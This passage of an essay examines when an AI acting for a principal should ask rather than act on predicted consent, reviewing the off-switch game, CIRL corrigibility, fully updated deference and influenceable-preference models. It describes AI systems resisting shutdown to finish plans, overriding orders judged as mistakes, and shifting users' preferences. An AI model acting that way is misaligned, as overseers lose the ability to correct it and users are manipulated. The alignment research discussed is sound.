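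### Whether later approval is a reason

If the young Russian is right to ignore his later contentment, when should predicted approval count at all? People rely on it constantly. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) describes choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to a film. Harman would be glad the next day to have worked, so working seems the right choice.

Harman formulates a principle, Reflection for Desires, that might justify this reasoning. Roughly, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you will be in at least as good a position to judge then as you are now, you should have that preference now. These conditions exclude preferences produced by a drug or misleading evidence. A similar principle for beliefs has some appeal, since a well-informed future self resembles an expert.

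But Harman argues that the principle for desires is false. Consider a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child. If she does, she will love the child and be glad that she did not wait. Her gladness will be reasonable and will not rest on any mistake. She should still wait, because her life would go much better if she did. Her later preference is reasonable because she loves a particular child, but at fourteen she has no child to love. Beliefs aim at the truth, which does not change in this way, whereas what it is reasonable to prefer can change with the people one loves and the person one has become.

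On Harman's view, predicted approval is useful when it indicates which option is better, as it does when you are deciding whether to write a paper. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, is more suspicious of such predictions. If the alternative to writing is an evening with an old friend, you will be glad whichever you choose, so predicting that you will be glad doesn't help you decide. Howard thinks a predicted attitude is informative only when compared with the attitudes that would follow from the other options.

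Howard's argument mainly concerns people who decide for others, so it is especially relevant to an AI acting for a principal. In one case, taken from the journalist A. J. Liebling, an old circus clown fondly recalled that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. Even if the father had correctly predicted his son's gratitude, he would have had no justification, because breaking the boy's legs closed off other lives and helped create the attitude that was supposed to excuse him. Howard adds that the son may have come to value clowning only because so little else was open to him. His gratitude would then be hard to distinguish from making the best of a bad situation.

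An AI that manages someone's affairs for years could produce approval in this way without any cruelty. If the director's agents moved her whole budget into vaccination, she might spend five years among vaccination experts and come to think the agents had been right. If they kept the clinic instead, she might spend those years visiting it and be equally pleased. The AI could correctly predict her approval in both cases, and together those predictions would give her no reason to prefer either budget.

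A prediction that someone will approve of a choice gives them a reason to make it if the approval reflects something they already care about. Someone who has never tasted pineapple but likes sweet fruit can reasonably trust a forecast that they will enjoy it. The forecast is a much weaker reason when the choice itself would produce the approval. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about such decisions before Paul, suggested avoiding sudden and irreversible steps where possible, for instance by living with a partner before marrying. An AI could use its forecasts to suggest such trials, which would give the person some experience before they commit.

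### A perfect prediction of consent

Much of the unease about acting on predictions comes from the fear that they will be wrong. We can set that fear aside by supposing that a predictor never errs about what a person would decide if asked. The director's agents consult it, learn that she would restore the clinic's grant, and do so without asking her.

Predicting that someone would consent is different from getting their consent. Suppose a neighbour takes your car for the afternoon, knowing that you would have said yes. You might not mind, but you never gave permission, even though you would have. If some decisions belong to a person, then someone who acts on an accurate forecast of that person's answer still acts without their authorisation.

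A perfect predictor would secure the value of getting what you would have decided, but not the value of deciding, which normally comes with it. Part of the value of deciding is practical, since people learn about their own priorities by making choices. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes autonomy as involving both competence, the ability to make and carry out informed judgments, and authenticity, which requires that the values guiding a person are their own. Getting the correct result does not by itself maintain a person's competence or authenticity.

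The rest of the value comes from making the decision oneself. If the trustees ask the director why the charity spent money on a small clinic, she can explain why the AI expected her to approve, but she cannot truthfully say that she weighed the matter and chose it. This may be unimportant for a printing contract, but it would matter a good deal in deciding whom to marry.

People seem to care how they reach some of their choices. In a study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) gave participants stories in which careful deliberation and intuition led to different choices. In one, participants chose between a partner who was the better match on paper, according to a method they believed to be accurate, and one with whom they felt a stronger connection. They leaned strongly towards the second and saw the choice as involving authenticity. Both ways of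 choosing were the participant's own, though, so the finding is only indirect evidence about letting an AI choose.

An obvious objection is that people regularly let others decide for them and are often glad to. They let a colleague book the hotel or a friend order the food. Buijsman and colleagues concede that a programmer who relies on an AI assistant may lose some ability to write code alone without serious loss of autonomy, provided the two together can do more than the programmer could before. A director who made every decision herself would have less time for the decisions she cares about.

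This reply shows that people need not make every decision themselves. But when the director delegates, she still decides what to hand over, and she can set limits, ask for an account and take the task back. The AI's authority comes from her decision to delegate. An AI might predict that she would delegate the choice if asked, but this is another forecast of consent. Anyone who doubts that the first forecast could authorise the grant has the same reason to doubt that the second could authorise the delegation.

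Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter will not be persuaded. They can reply that the rule against borrowing cars without permission exists because neighbours guess badly, and would be pointless if they never guessed wrong. This is hard to refute without assuming that people have authority over their own choices, which is the point in dispute. But the reply also implies that a perfect predictor could rightly run a person's whole life without ever consulting them, if each act matched what the person would have chosen. Many people would find that hard to accept.

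Someone must still choose which question even a perfect predictor answers. The director might say yes to the clinic if the agents showed her a photograph of its patients, and no if they showed her a spreadsheet. The predictor would report both answers correctly. If the agents asked her in person, she could object to the photograph, request the spreadsheet and take time to think.

The argument from consent seems to refute the claim that accuracy alone gives an AI authority over someone who could be asked. It is compatible with extensive use of prediction within limits the person has set. It applies less to people who cannot be asked, such as unconscious patients.

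### Keeping the ability to change one's mind

Even when the director has delegated freely and the agents stay within their limits, she may lose something if their forecasts gradually remove the occasions on which she would have changed her mind. Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann starts from the premises that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are problematic while others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence which changes take place. Ammann borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns the way a decision comes about more than its content.

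Ammann draws on John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty to explain why preventing legitimate change is a harm. People have often been wrong about what is right and what is good for them, even when they felt sure, so they should expect some of their present values to be mistaken too. They can live by their best current understanding, but they also have reason to protect the conditions that might lead them to see things differently. Mill made the argument about free speech, and later commentators extended it to people's freedom to revise their plans of life.

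People can lose the chance to change their minds without anyone forbidding it. Ammann adapts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of what happens when people put their values into explicit measures. When a school adopts grade averages, its teachers start to focus on what grades capture and overlook curiosity or wisdom, which makes them less likely to notice that the measure leaves something out. An AI that screens job applications against fixed criteria could make such a realisation even less likely. A human recruiter sometimes meets an unusual candidate and realises that the firm has been looking for the wrong thing, but if the AI has already rejected that candidate, the recruiter never meets them.

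*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar concern about personal assistants, which may hold users to their present values and keep them from experiences that would help them grow. It suggests that an assistant could partly avoid this by rapidly updating its model of the user. That should help when the user has already changed, but it will help less if the assistant has filtered out the experiences that would have changed them, because there will then be no change for it to learn from.

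An AI could go further by predicting how a person's preferences would develop and acting on that prediction. The philosopher Agnes Callard's work on aspiration suggests why this might not be enough. Someone who sets out to appreciate wine has only a vague idea of what there is to appreciate, and acts on provisional reasons that they expect to understand better later. An AI that bought wine to suit their present taste would hold them back, while one that correctly predicted their mature taste would buy bottles they could not yet enjoy. In both cases, the person would still not have learned about wine, which is what they wanted to do.

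A serious objection to protecting changes of value as such is that people may never want to lose their most basic values, and may think that only their views about how to realise them should change. Someone who cares about reducing suffering may welcome new evidence about which charities work, but not want to protect the possibility that they will stop caring. On this view, an AI should identify people's basic values and guard them. But it would have to identify them correctly, and if values are as tangled as Carlsmith thinks, people may be unable to say which of their own are basic. Mill's evidence also includes many people who were certain about their deepest commitments and were wrong.

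Mill's argument depends on fallibility. If an AI could predict every improvement in a person's values, past human errors would no longer show that the person had to find the improvements for themselves. Ammann's appeal to freedom as self-determination, the idea that people should shape their own lives, would still apply. Actual AI systems have only a short record of predicting changes of mind, so Mill's argument is enough to justify keeping some of the director's decisions open and letting her see cases she would not need to see if the forecast were right. It does not determine how many cases the agents should show her or which influences on her are legitimate.

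### When a prediction includes the reflection

Predicting the outcome of a long reflection might also raise a moral problem. An AI can predict from a few of the director's letters that she will object to a missing clinic. But to predict what she would believe after a century of travel, argument and grief, it might have to simulate that century in detail, including each of her doubts and disappointments. If a sufficiently detailed simulation of a mind has experiences, the AI would spare the director those hundred years by imposing them on a being who had not agreed to them and who might cease to exist once the prediction was complete.

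The argument works only if no shortcut would give the same answer and such a simulation could matter morally. Either assumption may be false. Astronomers predict eclipses from regularities in the moon's motion, and an AI might find similar regularities in how people's values develop, which would make the simulation unnecessary. Some philosophers also hold that a simulation of grief would involve no grief, just as a simulation of a storm makes nobody wet. Others think that what matters about a mind is the pattern of its activity, which a computer could share.

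The problem hardly arises for forecasts about next year's budget. It is more pressing for coherent extrapolated volition, because a detailed enough prediction of how all of humanity would reflect together might contain a whole simulated society. The designers would then have to ask what they owed its members, as well as whether its conclusions were correct. They could instead let actual people do the reflecting over their lifetimes, and use AI to protect them meanwhile.

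## Formal models of when an AI should ask instead of predict

Philosophers disagree about whether an accurate prediction could carry the authority of a person's own decision. Computer scientists have studied the narrower question of when an AI that aims only to do what is best for its principal would do better to ask than to predict. Their models treat the principal's answer as information, so a good enough prediction can make asking pointless. But an AI that wrongly judges its prediction good enough may not ask when it should.

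### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or press the switch. The action is worth U to the person, where U may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot tries to get the person as much value as possible but is unsure what U is. The person knows U but could not write it down for the robot in advance.

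The charity director's agents are in much the same position when they consider moving the clinic's grant to vaccination. They can move the money, drop the idea, or show her the proposal and wait. The last option is *deference*, leaving a decision to the principal instead of acting on one's own estimate.

If the agents act without asking, the director gets E[U] on average. They would do this only when E[U] is positive, so the best they can achieve without her is max(E[U], 0). If they ask and she judges correctly, she allows the change when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, which gives her E[max(U, 0)] on average. The gain from asking is therefore

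gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) − c

where c is the cost of asking, such as the director's time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that asking is free. The gain can then never be negative, because at worst the answer confirms what the agents would have done anyway. It is strictly positive whenever the AI thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

Suppose the agents forecast an 80% chance that the director will welcome the change, which would make it worth +10 to her, and a 20% chance that she will deeply regret it, which would make it worth −20. Acting yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Asking yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because she stops the change in the cases where it would hurt. The gain is 4 before the cost of asking. With other forecasts, the same payoffs give these results:

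| Chance that she welcomes the change | Best result without asking | Result of asking | Gain before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (drop the idea) | 5 | 5 |
| 67% | 0 (either choice) | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 80% | 4 (act) | 8 | 4 |
| 90% | 7 (act) | 9 | 2 |
| 99% | 9.7 (act) | 9.9 | 0.2 |

Asking is worth most at about 67%, where acting and dropping the idea are equally good. At 50% the agents are less sure how she will react, but asking is worth less because dropping the idea is clearly better than acting. At 99% asking gains almost nothing, and if it lowers the payoff by 0.5, the agents should move the money without asking. So in this model a prediction can replace the principal's answer if it is accurate and the AI is right about how accurate it is.

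### Misplaced confidence

The agents can only put their own probabilities into the formula. Suppose they believe the chance is 99% when it is really 80%. They calculate that asking would gain 0.2, which is less than the 0.5 subtracted for a question, so they act without asking. The director gets 4 on average, when asking would have given her 8, or 7.5 after subtracting the 0.5. Their overconfidence therefore loses her 3.5 on average.

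The opposite mistake does much less harm here. If the agents believe the probability is 80% when it is 99%, they ask a question that burdens her by 0.5 and benefits her by only 0.2, so she loses 0.3. This difference depends on how much each question burdens her. If the burden were 5, acting without asking would be right at either probability, and the overconfident agents would do no harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident AI is hard to correct and an underconfident one is not much use. They show that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but reduces the value it produces, and that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose among. Uncertainty therefore helps only when it matches the AI's actual rate of error, which designers have to measure.

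### When the principal makes mistakes

So far the director has always given the right answer. Suppose instead that she gives the wrong one with probability e, whichever way the truth lies. At 80%, asking then yields

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

which beats acting as long as she errs less than a third of the time. At 99%, asking yields 9.9 − 10.1e, which beats acting only if she errs less than about 2% of the time. The more confident the agents are, the fewer mistakes they will tolerate from her.

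Overconfidence does more damage when the director's answers can be wrong. An agent that puts the probability at 99%, and knows that the director errs one time in ten, expects asking to lower the average result by 0.81, so it will not ask even if asking carries no penalty. If the true probability is 80%, her imperfect answer would have raised the average result from 4 to 6.8.

People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a person who allows an action with probability

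π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here a large β means the person's choices are noisy, the reverse of its meaning in the earlier formula for Boltzmann rationality. With β = 5, the director would allow the good change 88% of the time and the bad one 2%. At a forecast of 80%, asking would yield about 7.0.

If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from free asking is

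gain = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

where π′ measures how steeply the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and P(correction) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the person's judgment, which counts for more when the robot is unsure. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the same number of corrections came at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

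*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the argument to a robot that receives a series of orders. The robot infers the person's preferences from the orders so far and takes the action that looks best, even if the latest order was for something else. Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model of the person, the best such robot outperforms one that always obeys, unless the person is perfectly rational. In the long run it follows an order only when the order is the best one. This is probably the clearest formal case for an AI that acts on its own model of what someone wants. But the result depends on the model being correct, and Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should for now err on the side of obedience.

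### Repeated questions and private knowledge

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, tested how well the off-switch result holds under small changes to the game. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a family of models in which an AI tries to serve a person's preferences while learning what they are. An AI is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

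Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the person answers the first proposal by telling the AI to shut down. The AI learns that this proposal was bad, but it might still find a good one in the remaining 99 rounds. So it drops that proposal, does nothing for the rest of the round, and then proposes something else, ignoring the instruction to shut down. Freedman and Gleave make the AI obey by also letting the person answer "wait". The AI can then infer from an instruction to shut down that nothing else it might propose is worth doing either.

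They also point out that people judge long plans less reliably than single steps. An AI could break its plans into small steps and ask about each one, which would make the answers more reliable but require many more questions. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be safe but practically useless. They are somewhat reassured that when their agents ignore an instruction to shut down, they typically pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person has just rejected.

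In the original game the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, someone wants to delete some files and knows which version of an operating system their computer runs, while the AI knows which version its deletion code was written for. Each version is equally likely, and so is each kind of code. Running the code has these values:

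| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person can judge only by their own system, so they refuse if it is old and agree if it is new, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since running old code loses at most 1. Asking every time is therefore not always best, even when the person is perfectly rational and there is no penalty for asking.

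Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss if the person has all the useful information the AI has, and that it never needs to defer if it has all the useful information the person has. Between these extremes, giving the person more information, or the AI less, can surprisingly lead the AI to defer less often.

The director's agents have information about vaccination that she lacks, but they don't know everything she knows about her own reactions. Her advantage shrinks as their forecasts improve, and a perfect forecast would leave them no reason to ask her. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) analyses the more ordinary situation in which each side still knows something the other doesn't. It gives exact rules for when deferring is best for both, but only for decisions that have no lasting effect on later ones.

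### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the person wants only by letting them decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation of the model, because a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, consult those sources, and only then choose what to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which examines when an AI would treat human overrides as a loss, adds that deference therefore depends on both the AI's sources of information and its calibration.

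A forecast of the director's reaction is one of these other sources. If the agents could learn as much from her letters as from her answer, they could get the full 8 without asking. If she errs one time in ten, asking yields 6.8, so they would do better with the forecast.

Yudkowsky and others call the general difficulty the problem of *fully updated deference*. An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it. But a better plan for it may be to keep running, learn all it can about what they want, and then pursue that by itself. Once it expects to learn nothing more from them, it has no further reason to defer. If it foresees reaching that point, it may resist being switched off now so that it can finish the plan.

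*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI whose designers wanted it to serve human preferences but only partly succeeded. It intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People say it should let them switch it off because it might have the colour wrong. The AI instead asks them their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and goes on to make red paperclips. Its uncertainty gave it a reason to consult people only about the colour.

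An AI can reach this point without being certain. Suppose the director's agents still think there is a 20% chance that she will regret the change, but have decided that her answer would be no more informative than a coin toss. They would then expect a payoff of 4 from acting and only 2 from asking, so they act.

In these models, an AI that has learned the truth does nothing wrong when it stops asking. The danger is that an AI may finish learning and still be mistaken.

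### The replies

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper. Russell objects that the paperclip AI could be certain of something so badly wrong only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero at the start. He argues that an AI that began with broad uncertainty would gradually learn what people want, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way. If it ended up only 0.1% away from people's real preferences, he says, they would probably still be far better off than if they had relied on their own efforts.

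Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule that people can now state to settle on something far from human values. The essay suggests that the two disagree mainly about whether an AI's model of people could end up wrong in a way that people cannot correct.

Ivan Vendrov has argued that fully updated deference is not a strong objection to building AI around uncertainty about what people want. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the objection is a good argument for a limited conclusion, that in the long run uncertainty does not avoid the basic difficulty of learning values. For Christiano, this difficulty includes working out what people want from behaviour that contains mistakes, and he was not persuaded that the available models of human error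 would solve that problem. Another participant asked why anyone would put a half-finished learning process into a very powerful agent when they could complete the learning first and inspect what it had learned.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* does not find the objection from fully updated deference very compelling, but agrees that uncertainty makes a difference only while there is still something to learn.

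Russell's reply seems right about an AI whose hypotheses include the truth and whose evidence can lead it there. Such an AI defers less as its forecasts improve, which is what a busy principal would want. But an AI with the wrong hypotheses can also stop expecting to learn more, and its calculation would look the same to the AI. Someone outside the AI has to be able to tell which kind of AI it is and act on that.

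### Reading a protest as a mistake

The principal may be unable to reveal an error simply by objecting, as Gleave explains in a comment on the essay co-written with Freedman. Suppose an AI is highly confident that you love vanilla ice cream, and you beg it for chocolate. It may infer that you are biased against admitting your plain tastes, and bring you vanilla.

Milli and colleagues show how an AI can be unable to learn from an objection because of how it models preferences. The director's agents might describe each budget only by how many people it helps and how quickly, and assume that she wants more of both. If she orders them to restore the clinic, which lowers both scores, no weighting of the two makes her order the best choice, so the agents treat it as an error. The order is evidence that their model leaves out loyalty, but they can't learn this because the model can't represent loyalty.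 Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind follows an order only if the order is optimal under some preferences the robot can represent.

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out features that mattered to the person obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving an AI's model too many features that might explain a person's orders rather than too few.

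*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single programming error can have the same effect. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the person and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In one case out of ten, a wrong sign in the AI's code makes it value the risky action at 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5. They gain at most 2 in each of the other cases, so they lose on average however they behave. An off switch does not help, because the faulty AI has no incentive to obey it.

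Hard-coding the AI to shut down on command gives the person a strategy worth 0.9 on average, but the benefit disappears if the AI can bypass the switch. Carey notes that a shutdown button is for cases where other safeguards have failed, so a proof that an AI will obey the button if its model of the person is correct offers little reassurance.

A partial remedy is to test the model against the person's orders before trusting it. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey every order for a trial period while it checks how often its own method would have chosen the same action. If the method often disagrees with the orders, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and no worse when none were. The charity could similarly test the agents' forecasts against the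 director's past decisions. If the forecasts make many of those decisions look like mistakes, she has reason to distrust the forecasts. Carey warns, however, that protecting a system against some kinds of modelling error still leaves it uncorrectable when it makes other kinds.

### Giving deference its own priority

An AI might also forecast how the director wants it to make decisions. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) describes an agent that turns off when its overseer presses the off button because the overseer prefers it to, even if it learns nothing about its other plans from the press. Christiano thinks even a crude model of a person can predict that they want a robot to stop when they press "off" and not to lie to them. The director's agents may be unable to forecast how much the clinic matters to her, but they need very little evidence to forecast that she would want to be asked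 before they drop a partner of eleven years. Christiano grants that an AI that has to learn this deference could learn it unreliably.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a goal in its own right. Nayebi adopts five established criteria for corrigibility. The AI must shut down when asked, must not stop people from asking, must not try to get itself shut down, must ensure that any agents it creates also obey, and must otherwise pursue its task. Nayebi first proves that an AI maximising a single ordinary reward cannot meet all five in every environment of a certain kind. The proposed AI therefore has five separate scores, which it combines as

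α1·U1 + α2·U2 + α3·U3 + α4·U4 + α5·U5

The scores reward, in descending order of weight, waiting for the person's decision, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects, and doing the task. The weights fall steeply enough that success at the task can never make up for a failure to wait.

In the director's case, the value of the task lies between −20 and 20. The first score is +1 if the agents wait and −1 if they act alone. If this score has a weight of 100 and the task has a weight of 1, waiting adds 200 to the total compared with acting alone, while the task can change the total by at most 40. The other three scores can be given suitable weights between 1 and 100. The agents will then ask whether they are 80% sure, 99% sure, or wrongly certain. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game the best policy is always to wait, whatever each side knows and however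 often the person errs. If the AI learns its scores imperfectly, the chance of a failure in that round rises at most in proportion to the errors in those scores.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses priorities of this kind. Under a non-Archimedean utility, no amount of one good compensates for the loss of another. The paper keeps uncertainty as well, and calls for the person's preferences about outcomes to be independent of their preferences about shutting the AI down.

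Nayebi's main theorem guarantees that the AI waits, but not that the result is good. Nayebi proves that a corrigible AI can still do harm, and that an AI can be beneficial without being corrigible. To guarantee benefit, Nayebi adds two conditions from *Human Control* by Carey and Everitt (2023). The first is that shutting down is not itself expected to be harmful. The second is vigilance, meaning that the person always stops the AI when the evidence available to them suggests that its action would be worse than stopping.

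A director with hundreds of decisions to review would find it hard to stay vigilant. Nayebi's model ignores the burden of answering questions, so the agents would send her every decision, and if she began approving them by reflex, the guarantee of benefit would no longer hold. The charity could apply Nayebi's ranking only to decisions the director has reserved for herself, but someone would have to choose those decisions, and the agents could not safely do so by predicting which ones she would mind them making.

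The 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, which must inherit the same five scores. The conditions are stricter than they first appear. The theorem discounts the future by a factor γ per round and requires each of three safety margins to exceed

2(α1 + α2 + α3 + α4 + B·α5) · γ/(1 − γ)

where B is the largest possible task value. One of the margins is smaller than α4. Since α4 is smaller than each of the three weights before it, this expression is more than 8·α4·γ/(1 − γ), and the requirement can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The AI must therefore give each round less than a ninth of the weight of the one before.

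The bound on failures also weakens quickly if the AI has learned its scores imperfectly. At γ = 0.1, the bound includes a factor that reaches 111 after three rounds and grows about tenfold with each further round. The theorem would not cover an agent planning a charity's budget for the year. Nayebi does not present the framework as a ready-made solution for current language models and leaves open how to learn the five scores in practice.

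### A principal who changes when asked

In these models, the person's preferences are set before the AI acts. In the off-switch game, U has its value from the start, and the person's answer reveals whether it is positive. Milli et al. and Carey describe the person's preferences with fixed parameters. Nayebi's AI waits for the person no matter what the person wants, but the model still measures benefit by a fixed value for each outcome.

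The director may not have a settled view until she sees the proposal. Suppose that moving the clinic's grant would be worth +10 by the standards she held that morning, and −20 by the standards she holds after reading what the clinic would lose. If the agents ask, she will refuse. Asking then leaves her 10 worse off by her earlier standards, which make her refusal the kind of mistake that a confident AI should overrule, but 20 better off by her later ones. The formula for the value of asking needs a single U, and it doesn't specify which standards U should represent. It also leaves out the possibility that the way the agents presented the proposal helped shape her later standards.

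## Formal models of how reliance on prediction changes the person and the model

In the off-switch game, an action has one fixed value for the director, whatever the agents show her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with a framework where people's standards change and an AI can change them. One can then suppose that the AI forecasts every change correctly, including those it causes, and still ask what it should do.

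### Preferences that an AI can change

Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the AI, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a *dynamic reward* MDP:

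M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of world states and A the set of actions. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how they judge events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition function T gives the probability that an action will move the world into a new state and the person into a new cognitive state. An AI that knew T would know how likely the person was to make any revision, and what could bring it about.

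Carroll and colleagues begin with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her later satisfaction, so it has learned to soothe her worries rather than urge her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and approves of the assistant's influence, though she might have been horrified by it when she gave the original instruction.

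A second example puts numbers on this conflict. In each round, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob scores a round of conspiracy theories at −100 and a round without them at 10. Seeing them converts him, and he then scores a round of them at 100 and a round without them at −100. If the AI stops, he returns to his old views. Over three rounds, the totals are:

| Who judges | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
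|---|---|---|
| Bob before conversion | 30 | −300 |
| Bob after conversion | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is in each round | 30 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues call such cases *normatively ambiguous*, because no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

A second example uses the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she hates the nudges. Once she has exercised, she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but would be less sure about Diana. No rule based only on the numbers can treat the two cases differently, so an AI could predict both people's revisions perfectly and still be unable to determine which of them to influence.

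### Eight rules for whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules an AI might follow. The table shows what an AI following each rule would do to Bob, who starts out unconverted, and to Derek, who wants most of all to be a poet. An AI could push Derek into becoming a poet, but he would hate the life once he was living it.

| Rule | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Derek |
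|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, with all influence on them ruled out | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
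| Myopic | The person's now, ignoring later steps | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Privileged | One set that designers choose as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

An AI that acts on predicted approval, and can also influence what the person will approve of, nearly follows the final-reward rule. This rule permits the most influence, and under it the AI would convert Bob even if it had only one round. Carroll and colleagues see a similar objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots in which people compare finished answers. A model can then score well by flattering the people who judge its answers or hiding information from them.

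Real-time reward can favour influence that the person never wants. Suppose someone in their usual cognitive state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence puts them in another state, where they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. They prefer inaction in both states. Over three rounds, inaction totals 15, but influencing them twice and then stopping totals 45 (0 + 20 + 25), because they score everything higher in the second state. Adding the scores requires assuming that scores from different selves are comparable, which Paul questioned in Pettigrew's method.

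Serving the person's initial preferences could trap them, even though it seems safer. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy material, and would convert him again if he recovered. Retraining the AI on his current preferences might not help, because a converted Bob would ask for more. Serving initial preferences can also push someone away from them, as Derek's case shows. The natural-shifts rule allows for some development by forecasting how the person would have changed without the AI, but it leaves out any attempt to help them improve on that.

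Limiting how far ahead the AI plans doesn't reliably prevent influence either. The AI gains from converting Bob if it plans three rounds ahead, but not if it plans only two. But an AI that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which pleases a reader now but makes them lose trust in the site later.

The constrained and ParetoUD rules err the other way, by restricting the AI too much. The constrained rule forbids the AI to alter how a person's preferences develop, so it would stop a tutor or therapist from doing much of what people want from them. ParetoUD allows influence if every version of the person that could come about would find the AI's policy at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another. This works for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher.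 All of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. For Bob and Diana, however, only inaction passes. The charity's agents would likewise have to leave unchanged any grant that some possible version of the director would object to changing.

In all these comparisons, the AI already knows what each possible self prefers and how its own actions would change those preferences, so better prediction could not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

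### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment*, the 2026 proposal that judges a course of events from a chosen end point, builds on this framework but objects that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. Since AI systems will influence preferences anyway, the paper considers how to keep that influence within limits. Its model arranges preferences in layers, from passing wants to practical goals, personal commitments, and abstract values, and tracks the person's beliefs separately. The model also separates the AI's actions from how its designers have it present information, since either can change the person.

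The AI tries to improve the person's estimated well-being over a whole course of events, τ, but its policy must meet five constraints. It must not set the layers of a person's preferences too far against one another. It may shift preferences only so far in total and so fast at each step, compared with a baseline such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. Where factual beliefs shape preferences, it must not be likely to make them less accurate. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should preserve their options. The remaining constraint, *reflective endorsement*, requires

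D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

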